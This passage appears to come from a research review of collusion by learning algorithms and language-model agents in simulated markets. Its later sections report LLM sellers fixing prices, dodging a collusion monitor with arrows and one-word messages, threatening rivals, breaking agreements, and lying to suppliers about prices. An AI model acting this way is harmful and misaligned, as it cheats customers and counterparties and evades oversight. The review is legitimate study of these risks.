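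Both mechanisms make prices less informative, reduce liquidity and increase mispricing. Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness by how much informed orders vary relative to noise orders, liquidity by how little an extra noise order adds to the market maker's inventory, and mispricing by the average gap between price and value. If the agents in the quiet baseline hold back halfway, prices move 58 percent of the way from the usual value to the true one, compared with 67 percent under competition. Informativeness is then about 23 percent lower than under competition, liquidity about 30 percent lower and mispricing 25 percent higher.

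In the quiet market, collusion added only about 10 a round to the two agents' combined profit. Each agent earned about 54, and the investors who trade against price movements lost 108. Two competing agents would have earned about 49 each. In the noisy market, these investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20.

### Is this collusion?

Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the paper's use of the word "collusion". He argued that collusion requires a secret agreement, whereas the abstract describes behaviour without any agreement, communication or intent. On this reading, the behaviour is an ordinary feature of markets.

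Dou and colleagues avoid the contradiction by defining collusion through behaviour. They say agents collude if they earn more than the Nash profit and any of them could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. They acknowledge that the learning bias might not count as collusion as Calvano and colleagues, whose 2020 simulations of pricing algorithms started much of this research, use the term. Goldstein adds that regulators came to demand evidence of communication or intent because people find it hard to collude without communicating, which may not be true of algorithms.

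Brown has a point about the learning bias. Agents that fail to notice a profitable order have little in common with a cartel, and calling both collusion could lead to the wrong remedy. But the claim that this is just how markets work leaves out the benchmark. Every informed trader limits its orders to avoid moving the price against itself, and the Nash profit already includes that restraint. Δ measures only what the agents earn beyond the Nash profit, and other investors pay for that excess whether or not it is called collusion.

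### Would it happen outside the simulation?

Firms have better algorithms than the simulation's Q-learning, which uses a table with 46,500 cells. Dou and colleagues chose Q-learning because economists can interpret it and many advanced methods build on it. They also found that giving the agents more to observe, such as past order flows or a longer price history, strengthened collusion through price triggers. This suggests that the simulation understates this form of collusion because its agents are simple.

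For the learning bias, the reverse is likely. A lower learning rate reduces the bias. The earlier version of the paper accepts that more advanced algorithms could disrupt it, but argues that no firm would want to adopt one because rivals would follow and everyone's profits would vanish. This assumes that firms can sustain a kind of collusion over their software. A firm that improved its agent in secret would earn more until the others caught up, and rivals in an anonymous market might not notice for some time.

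Evidence from more powerful learners is mixed. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) studied the pricing of goods and found that agents using deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network replaces the table, reached cooperative prices in some runs. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) found that deep-learning traders that use public signals disturb each other's learning, which lowers their profits and the market's efficiency and liquidity.

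Training time is a harder problem. At one trade a second during US market hours, 20 million rounds would take more than three years and 50 billion would take about 8,500 years. No firm would let an agent explore with real money for that long. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train trading agents in simulated markets before using them, so slow learning is no obstacle.

That reply works better for one mechanism than for the other. In the experiments, the two agents learn together and adapt to each other's reactions. Rival firms would train their agents separately, each against its own guess of how the others behave. It is an open question whether two such agents would recognise the same prices as suspicious when they traded against each other. But an agent that had learned in training to avoid large orders would keep avoiding them without needing anything from its rivals.

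In the simulated market, the asset's value, the noise and the other investors also follow the same pattern for billions of rounds, and no new trader enters. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* notes that reinforcement learning is a poor choice for control problems that change over time, compared with methods that use a model of the environment. In a real market, a change in volatility could make an ordinary price look like a defection, and an agent that had stopped exploring would be slow to relearn. Both simulated agents also know the asset's exact value. Real traders have different, imperfect estimates, which would make it harder to judge from the price whether a rival had ordered too much.

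Goldstein is more confident that the results carry over to real markets. People may behave differently in a laboratory, he argues, whereas an algorithm cannot detect whether it is in an experiment. This is true of a Q-learning agent, but the same algorithm will learn something else if the real market differs from the simulated one in noise or stability. Dou and colleagues themselves describe the study as a proof of concept and call for models fitted to market data.

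They also warn that an obvious remedy, limiting an algorithm's memory or complexity, might prevent price triggers but worsen the learning bias. In their low-noise market, removing the last price from the algorithms' memory ended collusion with no sign of this side effect, so the warning matters mainly where noise is high.

### Agents that plan ahead

The agents described so far gain by trading less, but Dou, Goldstein and Ji have since studied agents that can gain by jointly trading more. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) summarizes the research, and *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, October 2026) presents it to a general audience.

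The new market contains positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who would normally trade against a mispricing but are limited in how much they can trade. The informed agents still learn by reinforcement, but a planning module lets them anticipate how an order now will affect the states they face later. Goldstein contrasts this with the "reactive" Q-learning of the first study, where agents respond only to past outcomes.

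Suppose good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $103. Competing agents would push the price towards $103 and stop. Planning agents could keep buying together until it reached $106. The feedback investors would see the rise and buy, taking the price to $110, and the agents would then sell to them as it fell back to $103. When feedback trading was strong, the simulated agents discovered such strategies without communicating. They also learned to do the reverse, pushing a price too low and then buying. In slides on the work, Goldstein (2026) describes a crash-like reversal when the agents unwind their positions together.

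Coordination of this kind is harder to sustain than a cartel that holds back. Once the price reaches $110, each agent wants to sell before the other does, so neither still wants to follow the plan that suited both at the start. Deviations are also hard to punish if no large bubble forms. According to Dou, the agents overcome both problems with a compound version of the price-trigger rule. This finding is therefore more surprising than the earlier one, but it also depends on more conditions: agents with a planning module, enough investors who chase prices, and arbitrageurs who cannot correct the mispricing.

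Unlike a cartel that colludes by trading less, agents that build a bubble need larger holdings than their information alone would justify, so a tight position limit would restrict them. But if the agents belong to different firms, no single limit covers their combined buying.

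## Simulations of market makers and order-execution agents

In simulations of market makers and order-execution agents, the agents also usually end up better off than they would under competition. But in some of these simulations they had no way to punish a rival, so punishment cannot explain their gains.

Collusion among market makers means a wider spread than competition would produce. The markup is the spread minus the part that covers losses to better-informed customers.

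For execution agents, collusion means jointly holding back on selling. When two funds' agents sell the same share, each gets a better price by finishing before the other has pushed the price down. Both therefore sell early and get worse prices than if both had held back.

### Market makers that stop undercutting

Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, built a market similar to Glosten and Milgrom's. A share is worth either 0 or 4, with equal probability. A client wants to buy one share, which she values at its true worth plus or minus a random private amount with a standard deviation of 5. Two market makers, who do not know the true worth, each quote a price. The client takes the lower quote if it is below her valuation, and the market makers split the sale if their quotes are equal. Because clients are more likely to buy when the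 share is worth 4, a market maker breaks even at 2.68, above the average worth of 2. With prices in steps of 0.1, the highest price at which two rational competitors could settle is 2.8.

Colliard and colleagues then let two Q-learning agents choose among 139 prices for a million clients, and repeated this 1,000 times. In every run both agents ended on the same price, always above the competitive price of 2.68. The average was 4.97, more than four times as far above the asset's average worth of 2 as the competitive price was.

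The agents had no record of past prices or trades, so neither could make its price depend on what the other had done. Colliard and colleagues designed the experiment this way to rule out punishment, and they attribute the markup to slow learning. Suppose both agents quote 5. Each earns 0.30 per client on average, and cutting to 4.9 would raise that to 0.59 by winning every sale. But at 4.9 the profit from each client is 0, 0.9 or 4.9, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. An agent that tries 4.9 with a few unlucky clients will learn that undercutting does not pay.

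At high prices, the gain from undercutting is large enough for the agents to detect, and they did cut their prices over roughly the first 20,000 clients. The gain is harder to detect at lower prices, because it shrinks while the noise hardly falls. At a price of 3.5, the same formulas give a gain of only 0.11. By then, the agents are also experimenting less and less.

Colliard and colleagues also tested whether a firm could gain by changing how its agent learns, for instance by making it experiment more so that it takes the whole market. They let one dealer switch among nine combinations of learning rate and exploration, but even after 1,000 runs, none was reliably more profitable than the original. An agent that learns to undercut wins all the clients for a while, but its rival then earns nothing, tries other prices and eventually cuts its own, so both end up sharing a thinner margin. This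 affects the firm much as punishment would, although neither agent can anticipate it.

Colliard and colleagues do not call this tacit collusion. *The Invisible Handshake* (2025) defines the term more broadly, as coordination that arises when separate agents adapt to a shared environment, and that definition might cover this case.

### Dealers with inventory limits

Cont and Xiong (2023), in *Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets*, replaced the table of prices with neural networks and made the market more realistic. Clients asked all the dealers for quotes at once, trading was continuous, and each dealer quoted buy and sell prices that depended on its inventory. The paper compared the learned spreads with the Nash spread and the spread that would be best for the dealers jointly. The dealers shared no information, yet they learned spreads above the Nash level. Dealers in Xiong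 and Cont's earlier model, in *Interactions of market making algorithms*, also learned without sharing price information.

Each dealer in the 2023 model has a hard inventory limit and stops buying or selling when it reaches that limit. The dealers therefore stayed within their risk limits even while charging more than competition would allow. A position limit doesn't prevent this kind of coordination, because a dealer can earn more per trade without holding a larger position.

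### Two agents selling the same share

In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, Lillo and Macrì (2026) gave two agents 100 shares each to sell over ten steps, starting at a price of $10. Each share in an order lowers the price the seller gets for that order by 0.2 cents and the price both agents get for all later sales by 0.1 cents.

The joint cost is lowest when both agents sell ten shares at every step. By the model's price equations, each then loses $11.00 to price impact. An agent that knew its rival would do this could sell 24 shares in the first step, finish in eight steps and lose only about $9.70, while the rival's loss would rise to $13.40. If both try to sell ahead of each other, they reach the Nash benchmark, where each sells about 19 shares in the first step and 4 in the last, and loses about $11.20. Compared with that benchmark, selling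 at the even pace saves each agent only 2 percent, while an agent that defects from the even pace would save 12 percent.

Lillo and Macrì trained 20 pairs of agents at each of three levels of noise. Each agent saw the time, its own remaining shares and the last price, but not its rival's orders. With almost no noise, most pairs had average costs between the Nash benchmark and the joint optimum. With more noise, only about half did, and in most of the others one agent sold faster and had lower costs at its rival's expense. The average pace across all pairs was close to even, but this is misleading because a fast seller and a slow one also average out to an even pace.

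The training could have favoured restraint, because the agents' random orders were centred on the even pace. Lillo and Macrì therefore repeated it with random orders centred on the Nash schedule, and the average pace still came out close to even. When they fixed one agent to the Nash schedule, the other learned that schedule too, which is the best reply. Similarly, when Colliard and colleagues fixed one market maker's price at 5, the other most often settled on 4.9. In both studies, an agent could learn to compete against a rival whose behaviour was fixed, but competition weakened when both agents were learning at once.

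Lillo and Macrì do not conclude that the agents colluded, because they did not test how an agent responds when its rival is forced to defect.

The result matters for risk limits because sellers that hold back, unlike informed traders, keep larger positions for longer. Halfway through, an even pace leaves each agent with 50 shares, compared with 30 on the Nash schedule. A cap of 30 shares at that point would rule out the joint optimum, so the behavior of agents that had learned to sell evenly would conflict with the limit even if their training never referred to it.

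### A test in an electricity market

Electricity is also traded repeatedly among a few firms. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) simulates this trade with agents that can punish one another. Four generators submit bids, and a market operator buys the cheapest power that the transmission lines can carry. Each agent sees its own output and profit and the price at every location, and it remembers past rounds. The 18 simulated settings differ in demand, in how much the generators' costs vary, and in whether the lines can become congested.

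Markups over cost were generally modest without congestion and much higher with it, especially when demand was high and the generators had similar costs. The higher markups could come from market power alone, without collusion. When a line is full, a distant generator cannot deliver more power however low it bids, so the local generator can raise its price.

To tell the two apart, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou took three of the congested settings and made one generator switch to maximising its immediate profit. In the two settings with low demand, rivals cut their bids, the defector's profit fell, and bids then drifted back up. In one of these, one generator hardly took part in the punishment and left it to the other two. In the third setting, with medium demand, the rivals did not respond like this and the defector kept its gain.

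They then retrained the agents with almost no memory and little concern for future profit. The punishments disappeared, but the bids did not fall consistently. So congestion alone may explain much of the markup, even in the two settings that looked like collusion.

This is evidence that learning agents can enforce high prices in a traded market, but weaker evidence that congestion causes them to do so. The researchers chose the three settings because they looked suspicious. They did not run the punishment test in any market without congestion. During training, the part of each agent that evaluates its bids could use information about the whole market, which competing firms would not normally share.

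Inventory limits could affect competition in financial markets much as transmission-line limits do in electricity markets. A dealer that has reached its limit cannot undercut its rivals on the side of the market that would add to its position, so the remaining dealers face less competition. None of these studies tests that possibility.

### Which market structures favour wide spreads

| Condition | Effect on the markup | Evidence |
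|---|---|---|
| Larger tick size | Can block undercutting, but leaves fewer prices to learn about | Cartea and colleagues; Colliard and colleagues |
| More rivals | Lower | Colliard and colleagues |
| More noise | Higher for market makers; less joint restraint among sellers | Colliard and colleagues; Lillo and Macrì |
| Better-informed customers | Lower, although the spread is wider | Colliard and colleagues |
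| Visible quotes | Not needed for a markup, but help punishment | Cont and Xiong; Seredyński and Tsaousoglou |
| Similar algorithms | Largely untested | Colliard and colleagues; Cartea and colleagues |

**Tick size.** *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets* (Cartea, Chang and Penalva, 2022) shows how a large tick, the smallest step between two prices, can protect a wide spread. In its model, two market makers with no costs choose how far above the middle of the market to sell. Less efficient competitors cap the price at 2. The cheaper quote usually wins the order, but random delays in messages to the exchange sometimes let the other quote win.

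Suppose the tick is 1, so the only useful prices are 1 and 2, and the cheaper quote wins 88 percent of the time. If both agents quote 2, each earns 1 per order on average. Undercutting would earn only 0.88, so neither agent does so. If both quote 1, each earns 0.50, and raising the price would earn only 0.24. Both outcomes are stable, and the agents' starting strategies determine which one they reach. For the simplest algorithms in the study, about 76 percent of starting points lead to the lower price. With a tick of 0.1, only 1.0 and 1.1 are stable prices under the formulas, so the agents can gain at most 0.1 by settling on the higher one. Cartea and colleagues call the higher price tacit collusion, although no threat is needed to sustain it.

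Colliard and colleagues found the opposite over part of the range, where cutting the tick from 1 to 0.1 widened the spread. Their agents had the same number of experiments for about ten times as many prices, so they learned less about each. When the researchers raised exploration to give every price the same number of tries, smaller ticks narrowed the spread. The two studies' results are therefore consistent about the incentive to undercut, and Cartea and colleagues also found that learning slows as the tick shrinks.

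Evidence from real markets is mixed. *Tick Size Wars* reports that trading costs fell when some exchanges cut their tick sizes, especially for shares whose spreads had been kept wide by the old tick. But Dyhrberg, Foley and Svec (2022), in *When Bigger is Better*, argue that ticks too small to matter economically encourage undercutting and harm market quality.

**Number of rivals.** In the standard theory, two market makers with equal costs are enough for full competition. Colliard and colleagues' learning agents needed more, and the spread fell gradually as the number of agents rose towards ten. Undercutting is easier to learn with more agents, because each gives up less profit by leaving the shared price. When all agents quote a price of 5, each earns 0.30 if there are two of them and 0.12 if there are five, while a lone undercutter earns 0.59 in both cases.

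**Noise.** Market makers charged higher markups when clients' private valuations varied more or the asset was more volatile, because both made it harder to learn how profitable undercutting was. Among the sellers, however, noise reduced the number of pairs that shared the savings. Noise also had mixed effects among the informed traders, weakening price triggers but strengthening the learning bias. The comparison is tentative because nobody has established why the sellers held back.

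**Adverse selection.** When customers were better informed, the market makers quoted wider spreads but earned smaller markups. Colliard and colleagues isolated this effect with a second market in which customers were just as likely to buy but knew nothing about the share's worth. Large profits were more common in that market, and the profit from undercutting a price of 5 had a variance of 2.93, compared with 1.81 when customers were informed. Informed customers made the feedback steadier, so undercutting was easier to learn. Markups may therefore be highest in assets where customers know no more than the dealer.

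The spread also adjusted unevenly to changes in volatility. When the researchers suddenly made the asset more volatile, which raises the cost of trading with informed clients, the average gap between the asset's price and its value rose from about 3 to nearly 4 within a few hundred clients. An equally large fall in volatility left the gap unchanged, because lower costs raised the agents' profits at their current price and gave them no reason to try another.

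In *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026), market makers' profits tended to rise as the market became better informed, because informed trading also moves prices towards the true value. This does not directly contradict Colliard and colleagues, since higher profits need not mean a larger markup over the competitive price. *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information* (2026) examines a market maker that knows more than its rivals. Unlike an informed customer, it never trades against its rivals' quotes, so they have less reason to widen their spreads. When competition for the next order was close, the less informed market makers quoted tighter spreads as the informed one did.

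**Visibility of quotes.** Hiding quotes would not be enough to prevent wide spreads, because the agents of Colliard and colleagues, Cartea and colleagues, and Cont and Xiong reached them without access to each other's quotes. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's generators saw only prices and their own results, and that was enough to punish a defector. In theory, visible quotes help a cartel by exposing defectors, but none of these studies tests this directly by comparing visible and hidden quotes in the same market.

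**Similarity of algorithms.** Nearly all the main experiments pair agents of the same design, so they provide little evidence about what happens when designs differ. When Colliard and colleagues gave one dealer a learning rate ten times lower, its profit fell from 0.28 to 0.10 per client, but this measures the slow learner's loss, not the effect on customers. Cartea and colleagues proved that several methods settle on a stable price in their two-agent market, whereas ordinary Q-learning can get stuck with one agent earning less than it could. Q-learning often ended above even the highest stable price. A market of Q-learners might therefore have wider spreads because Q-learning is a poor method, not because the agents are alike.

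### Entry and better-informed firms

No new competitors enter these simulations after the market makers have settled on a price. In Colliard and colleagues' market, a newcomer that quoted 4 while the two incumbents stayed at 5 would earn 0.42 per client, more than either incumbent had been earning. Colliard and colleagues argue that a rational dealer facing a learning agent would not keep undercutting it, because this would start a price war and end the profits for both. That is a reason for an established dealer to go along with high prices, but it is less convincing for an outsider, which earns nothing until it enters, and it gets weaker as more outsiders arrive. Cartea and colleagues do include outside competitors, but these have higher costs and only cap the price.

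The agents also start with almost no knowledge of their market. A real firm has trading records and pricing models, and could work out, without testing it on thousands of clients, that quoting 4.9 earns more than sharing the sales at 5. This knowledge would remove much of the markup that comes from slow learning, but not a markup caused by a coarse tick or by rivals that punish price cuts, because even an agent that understood its market perfectly would have a reason to keep its price up.

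Slow learning could still matter in conditions that real firms rarely encounter. Colliard and colleagues ran a version where two clients arrive before the share's value is revealed. A purchase by the first client should raise the competitive price from 2.8 to 3.4. The agents raised theirs from 4.8 to 5.8, because they had fewer chances to learn what to charge after a purchase than what to charge the first client. Colliard and colleagues suggest that the same weakness could make liquidity disappear after unusual events and might help explain flash crashes.

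## Experiments in which language-model agents negotiate and exchange messages

The simulated agents described so far could affect one another only through their prices and orders. Language-model agents can also write to each other, so one can propose a price floor and the others can accept it. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, they often did so without being told to collude, though it is less clear that they profited.

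### How language models trade without talking

Most stock and futures exchanges use a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can post offers at any time. The highest bid and the lowest ask stay publicly visible until somebody accepts or improves on them. If the best bid is $1.80 and the best ask is $2.30, a new seller can sell at $1.80 immediately, or ask $2.29 and hope that a buyer accepts.

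In experiments on this kind of market that Vernon Smith published in 1962, each human trader knew only their own limit, meaning the most a buyer could pay or the least a seller could accept. Prices still settled near the competitive level, where supply equals demand, within a few rounds.

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) replaced Smith's human traders with language models. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers had price limits spread evenly from $0.75 to $3.25, so a competitive market would produce six trades at $2.00. The agents could not send messages. The table shows the fifth and last round, averaged over ten runs for each model. Price dispersion is the typical distance of a trade from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

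| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price dispersion | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |

Only the smallest model, GPT-5.4 mini, moved steadily towards the competitive price as people do. Most agents improved on the best offer by one cent at a time, so closing a one-dollar spread took 100 of the 300 turns in a round. Gemini's agents accepted an offer once the spread had narrowed to about 50 cents, but the GPT-5.4 agents rarely accepted one until the spread was almost zero, and they often ran out of turns. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that a longer round might therefore have produced more trades.

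Average prices in single rounds ranged from 18 cents below the competitive level to 33 cents above it, although the agents had no way to agree on anything. Struski and colleagues conclude that a price above the competitive level is weak evidence of collusion among language models. One-cent price cuts, which other researchers have read as signals between colluding sellers, are also weak evidence. A better test is to compare the same agents with and without a message channel.

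### Five sellers that can talk

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) compared ten sessions in which sellers could message each other with ten in which they could not. Five sellers and five buyers, all run by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, traded an unnamed metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. Each agent could trade one lot per round, and the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set the price halfway between them. In the sessions with messaging, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The prompt did not suggest using the channel to collude.

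The researchers then changed the sellers' prompts. In the oversight condition, they warned sellers that the exchange was monitoring their messages and would revoke the licence of any seller it found colluding. A separate model scored the messages for collusion, and if it ever gave the highest score, the sellers could send at most five characters per message for the rest of the session. In the pressure condition, the researchers added a message from the company's chief executive saying that management was tracking the seller's average trade price and would decommission the seller if it did not keep healthy margins.

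| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

The last column is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing the total profit by the average margin over the $80 cost. The sellers could have sold 150 lots.

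When the sellers could exchange messages, their asking prices stayed higher and grew more alike over the session, and their written reasoning contained more plans to coordinate. But they seem to have sold only about half as much, because the buyers were also agents and could refuse to pay. A cartel of sellers gains only if its customers would rather pay more than wait. The difference in profit is uncertain because the 95 percent intervals overlap, running from $381 to $521 with messages and from $385 to $919 without, and so do the intervals for the trade price.

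Agrawal and colleagues use $90, the midpoint between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value, as the competitive price. But with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100, so the average price of $90.52 is not by itself a sign of collusion. The case for collusion depends on the difference between conditions and on what the agents wrote. One seller under pressure told the others: "Patience in early hours can lead to stronger profits for all."

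Oversight lowered prices but did not end the attempts to coordinate. When they could no longer send longer messages, some sellers sent a downward arrow, which could mean "lower your price", or the single word "wait". One planned a message that would appear open "without signaling collusion or price fixing". The experiment cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the five-character limit.

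Pressure had a much larger effect than oversight. When the sellers received both messages, the average price was only ten cents lower than under pressure alone, so a conduct rule backed by the threat of losing a licence hardly restrained them. However, the high prices are not all due to collusion. A seller judged on its average price does better by selling one lot at $96 than ten at $90, so it has a reason to hold out whatever its rivals do. Agrawal and colleagues also raise this possibility.

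The measure of coordination also has a weakness. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, read each seller's reasoning and scored it from 1 to 4. It gave nearly the same scores when it read the same text ten times, but that doesn't show the scores were accurate.

Sellers run by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet coordinated less than GPT-4.1 sellers and cut their prices more readily to make a sale. Average prices were $88.63 for Claude sellers, $91.44 for GPT-4.1 sellers and $89.37 for a mixed group. The mixed group earned the most, although again the intervals overlap.

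*Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes more organised collusion in another auction with a chat channel. Without any hint in the prompt, the agents agreed on price floors, enforced them, and took turns at the profitable trades. Taking turns settles who gets each sale, which a price floor alone does not do. The share of games with an illegality score of 7 or more was 75 percent for xAI's Grok 4, 51 percent for OpenAI's o3 and 32 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

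### Dividing a market without a word

Agents can also divide a market without exchanging messages. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), two firms run by the same language model decided how much to produce of two goods, A and B. In the main setting, the first firm could make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the second firm had the opposite costs. The price of each good was $100 minus $0.50 for every unit of that good the two firms sold. The firms could not communicate and did not know each other's profits.

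By these formulas, two competing firms would each sell both goods at $63.33 and earn about $1,444 per round. If each firm sold only the good it made more cheaply, it could sell 60 units at $70 each and earn $1,800. In an example run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the market completely. Buyers' gains fell to 73 percent of the competitive level, close to the 67 percent that two perfect monopolies would leave them.

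Either firm could have earned an extra $200 a round by returning to the other's market and selling 20 units at $60, which would have cost its rival $600. If the rival then went back to full competition, each firm would earn $356 a round less than by dividing the market. That threat would deter any firm with a discount factor of at least 0.36. Lin and colleagues infer that the agents stayed out because they expected retaliation, and a GPT-4.1 agent's notes do include a reminder to watch for "sudden retaliation".

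The prompt complicates this reading. The agents were advised that producing none of a good could be justified when its cost was high, which is close to a recommendation to specialise. But they were also urged to keep testing changes of 15 to 20 units, and a test of that size in the abandoned market would have been profitable. The firms still divided the market in a run where their costs differed by only a dollar, so the cost difference is probably not the whole explanation. Lin and colleagues did not force a firm back into the market to see whether its rival would retaliate. The division was also not always permanent, since one Claude agent wrote that it saw a chance to re-enter profitably.

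Two bond dealers could divide their market in the same way by each quoting unattractive prices for the bonds the other specialises in, which would leave no messages for an investigator to find.

### Price-fixing by email

The clearest examples of open agreement come from tests in which models run simulated vending machines. In Vending-Bench, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, a model gets $500 and a machine and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. In the "Arena" version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. In a July 2026 test, they emailed under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

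Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 joined a price cartel in a simulation. Before accepting the proposal, the model considered whether a rival might report it, since the simulation has a tool for reporting unfair behaviour. It decided that the rules allowed price coordination, and it raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent. It also frequently threatened price wars against agents that undercut the agreed prices. It warned one rival by email that it and its partner had far deeper reserves and that the rival "would bleed out first".

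Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 initiated every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations and GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered presenting it as "market stabilization". In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to collude, though a larger share of its emails concerned coordination.

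The agreements did not always hold. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report on the July test, in which the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so with three sellers, a one-cent cut can nearly triple a seller's sales until the others respond. The sellers could have learned that undercutting is profitable without an agreement, but Sol knew exactly which price to undercut because the others had agreed to it.

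Colluding did not make a model win, either. Fable 5 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times in four games and never took part. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude either, and GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. A trading firm could therefore change how its agent treats rivals by installing a new version of the model, without changing the prompt or strategy.

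The agents often recognised that they were in a simulation, which makes their choices harder to interpret. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying refunds because the customers were simulated, and the same reasoning could make a model more willing to fix prices in a test than in a real market. But when Opus 4.8 refused to collude, Andon Labs found that it seemed to be motivated more by worry about consequences within the simulation than by ethics.

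### One buyer and one seller

When two agents bargain alone, the first risk is that they miss a deal that would benefit both. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) had the same models trade the same goods under five sets of rules. Four buyers valued a good at between 50 and 100, and four sellers had costs between 30 and 85. In the bargaining version, Chupilkin paired buyers and sellers at random. Each made one proposal, and a pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the ask.

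The agents realised 56.4 percent of the possible gains by bargaining, compared with 71.5 percent in a continuous double auction and 88.6 percent in a call market, which matches everyone's sealed offers at once. Some of that loss comes from the random pairing, which can put a buyer with a seller whose cost is too high. If every pair with something to gain had traded, they would have realised about 84 percent on average, so the agents captured about two-thirds of the gains available to them. Each agent could make only one proposal, so it had no chance to correct an offer that was slightly too greedy.

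Pairs of agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash realised 81 percent of the gains, while pairs using Claude Sonnet 4.5 realised only 33 percent. In the double auction, however, Claude did far better than Gemini. All the agents in a market used the same model, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents using a stronger model gain at the expense of agents using a weaker one.

Vending-Bench offers some evidence on that question, because different models negotiate with the same kinds of simulated supplier. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that the newer Opus 4.8 accepted. Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Bargaining ability can therefore differ greatly between models, and a newer model is not necessarily better. However, these results come from negotiations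 with simulated suppliers, not between the two models.

Part of the advantage came from lying. A buyer can claim to have a better alternative, and the seller often cannot check. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the invented price. In another run, the model multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as an earlier distributor's prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model or its reasoning shows that it invented the number.

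In the earlier bond negotiation, a second seller saved the buyer four cents a bond, or $2,000 on 50,000 bonds. The buyer would save just as much by inventing a second seller, if the dealer believed the claim. The buyer's firm would be responsible for the false statement, perhaps without knowing that its agent had made it.

An agent can also hurt the person it works for by paying too much. Chupilkin told buyers in the prompt not to pay more than the good was worth to them. Struski and colleagues did the same, but their exchange would have accepted higher bids. Their figures for total gains cannot reveal overspending, because whatever a buyer overpays goes to the seller. A budget that a firm gives a negotiating agent only in its prompt is the same weak kind of limit as trading rules stated there.

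### From vending machines to securities

Collusion is easier among vending-machine sellers than on a stock exchange because the sellers are few, have names and email addresses, and can each see a one-cent price cut and who made it. On an anonymous exchange, cheating is hard to trace, and an agent would not know whom to invite into a cartel. Agrawal and colleagues present their market to the agents as part of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, but they give the sellers a private group chat, which no ordinary exchange offers its traders. For real trading agents to exchange such messages, a firm would have to connect its agent to its rivals' agents or leave it with general access to email.

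The results transfer better to markets where traders know each other. Many bonds are traded through direct negotiation between dealers and clients, and agents that bargain over prices there need some way to exchange messages. If the same channel also connected dealers' agents to each other, most of the conditions for an explicit agreement would be in place, except for buyers who take the best price currently on offer. A vending customer buys the cheapest drink available at that moment, but a pension fund's agent can wait or try another dealer, as the buyers who held out against the five sellers did.

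The value of the good also stays fixed in the auction experiments. In a securities market, a dealer that lowers its price may be defecting from the cartel or responding to new information about the bond. Another cartel member could ask why the price fell, but given Sol's $2.14, it would have little reason to believe the answer.

Record-keeping makes open agreements riskier in finance. Ren and colleagues note that brokers' records and order audit trails let a supervisor reconstruct what an agent ordered and when, but no longer why. Messages as frank as those in the vending experiments would explain some of the agent's reasons, if the firm keeps them and somebody reads them. A supervisor would learn less from the arrows and single words that the metal sellers resorted to.

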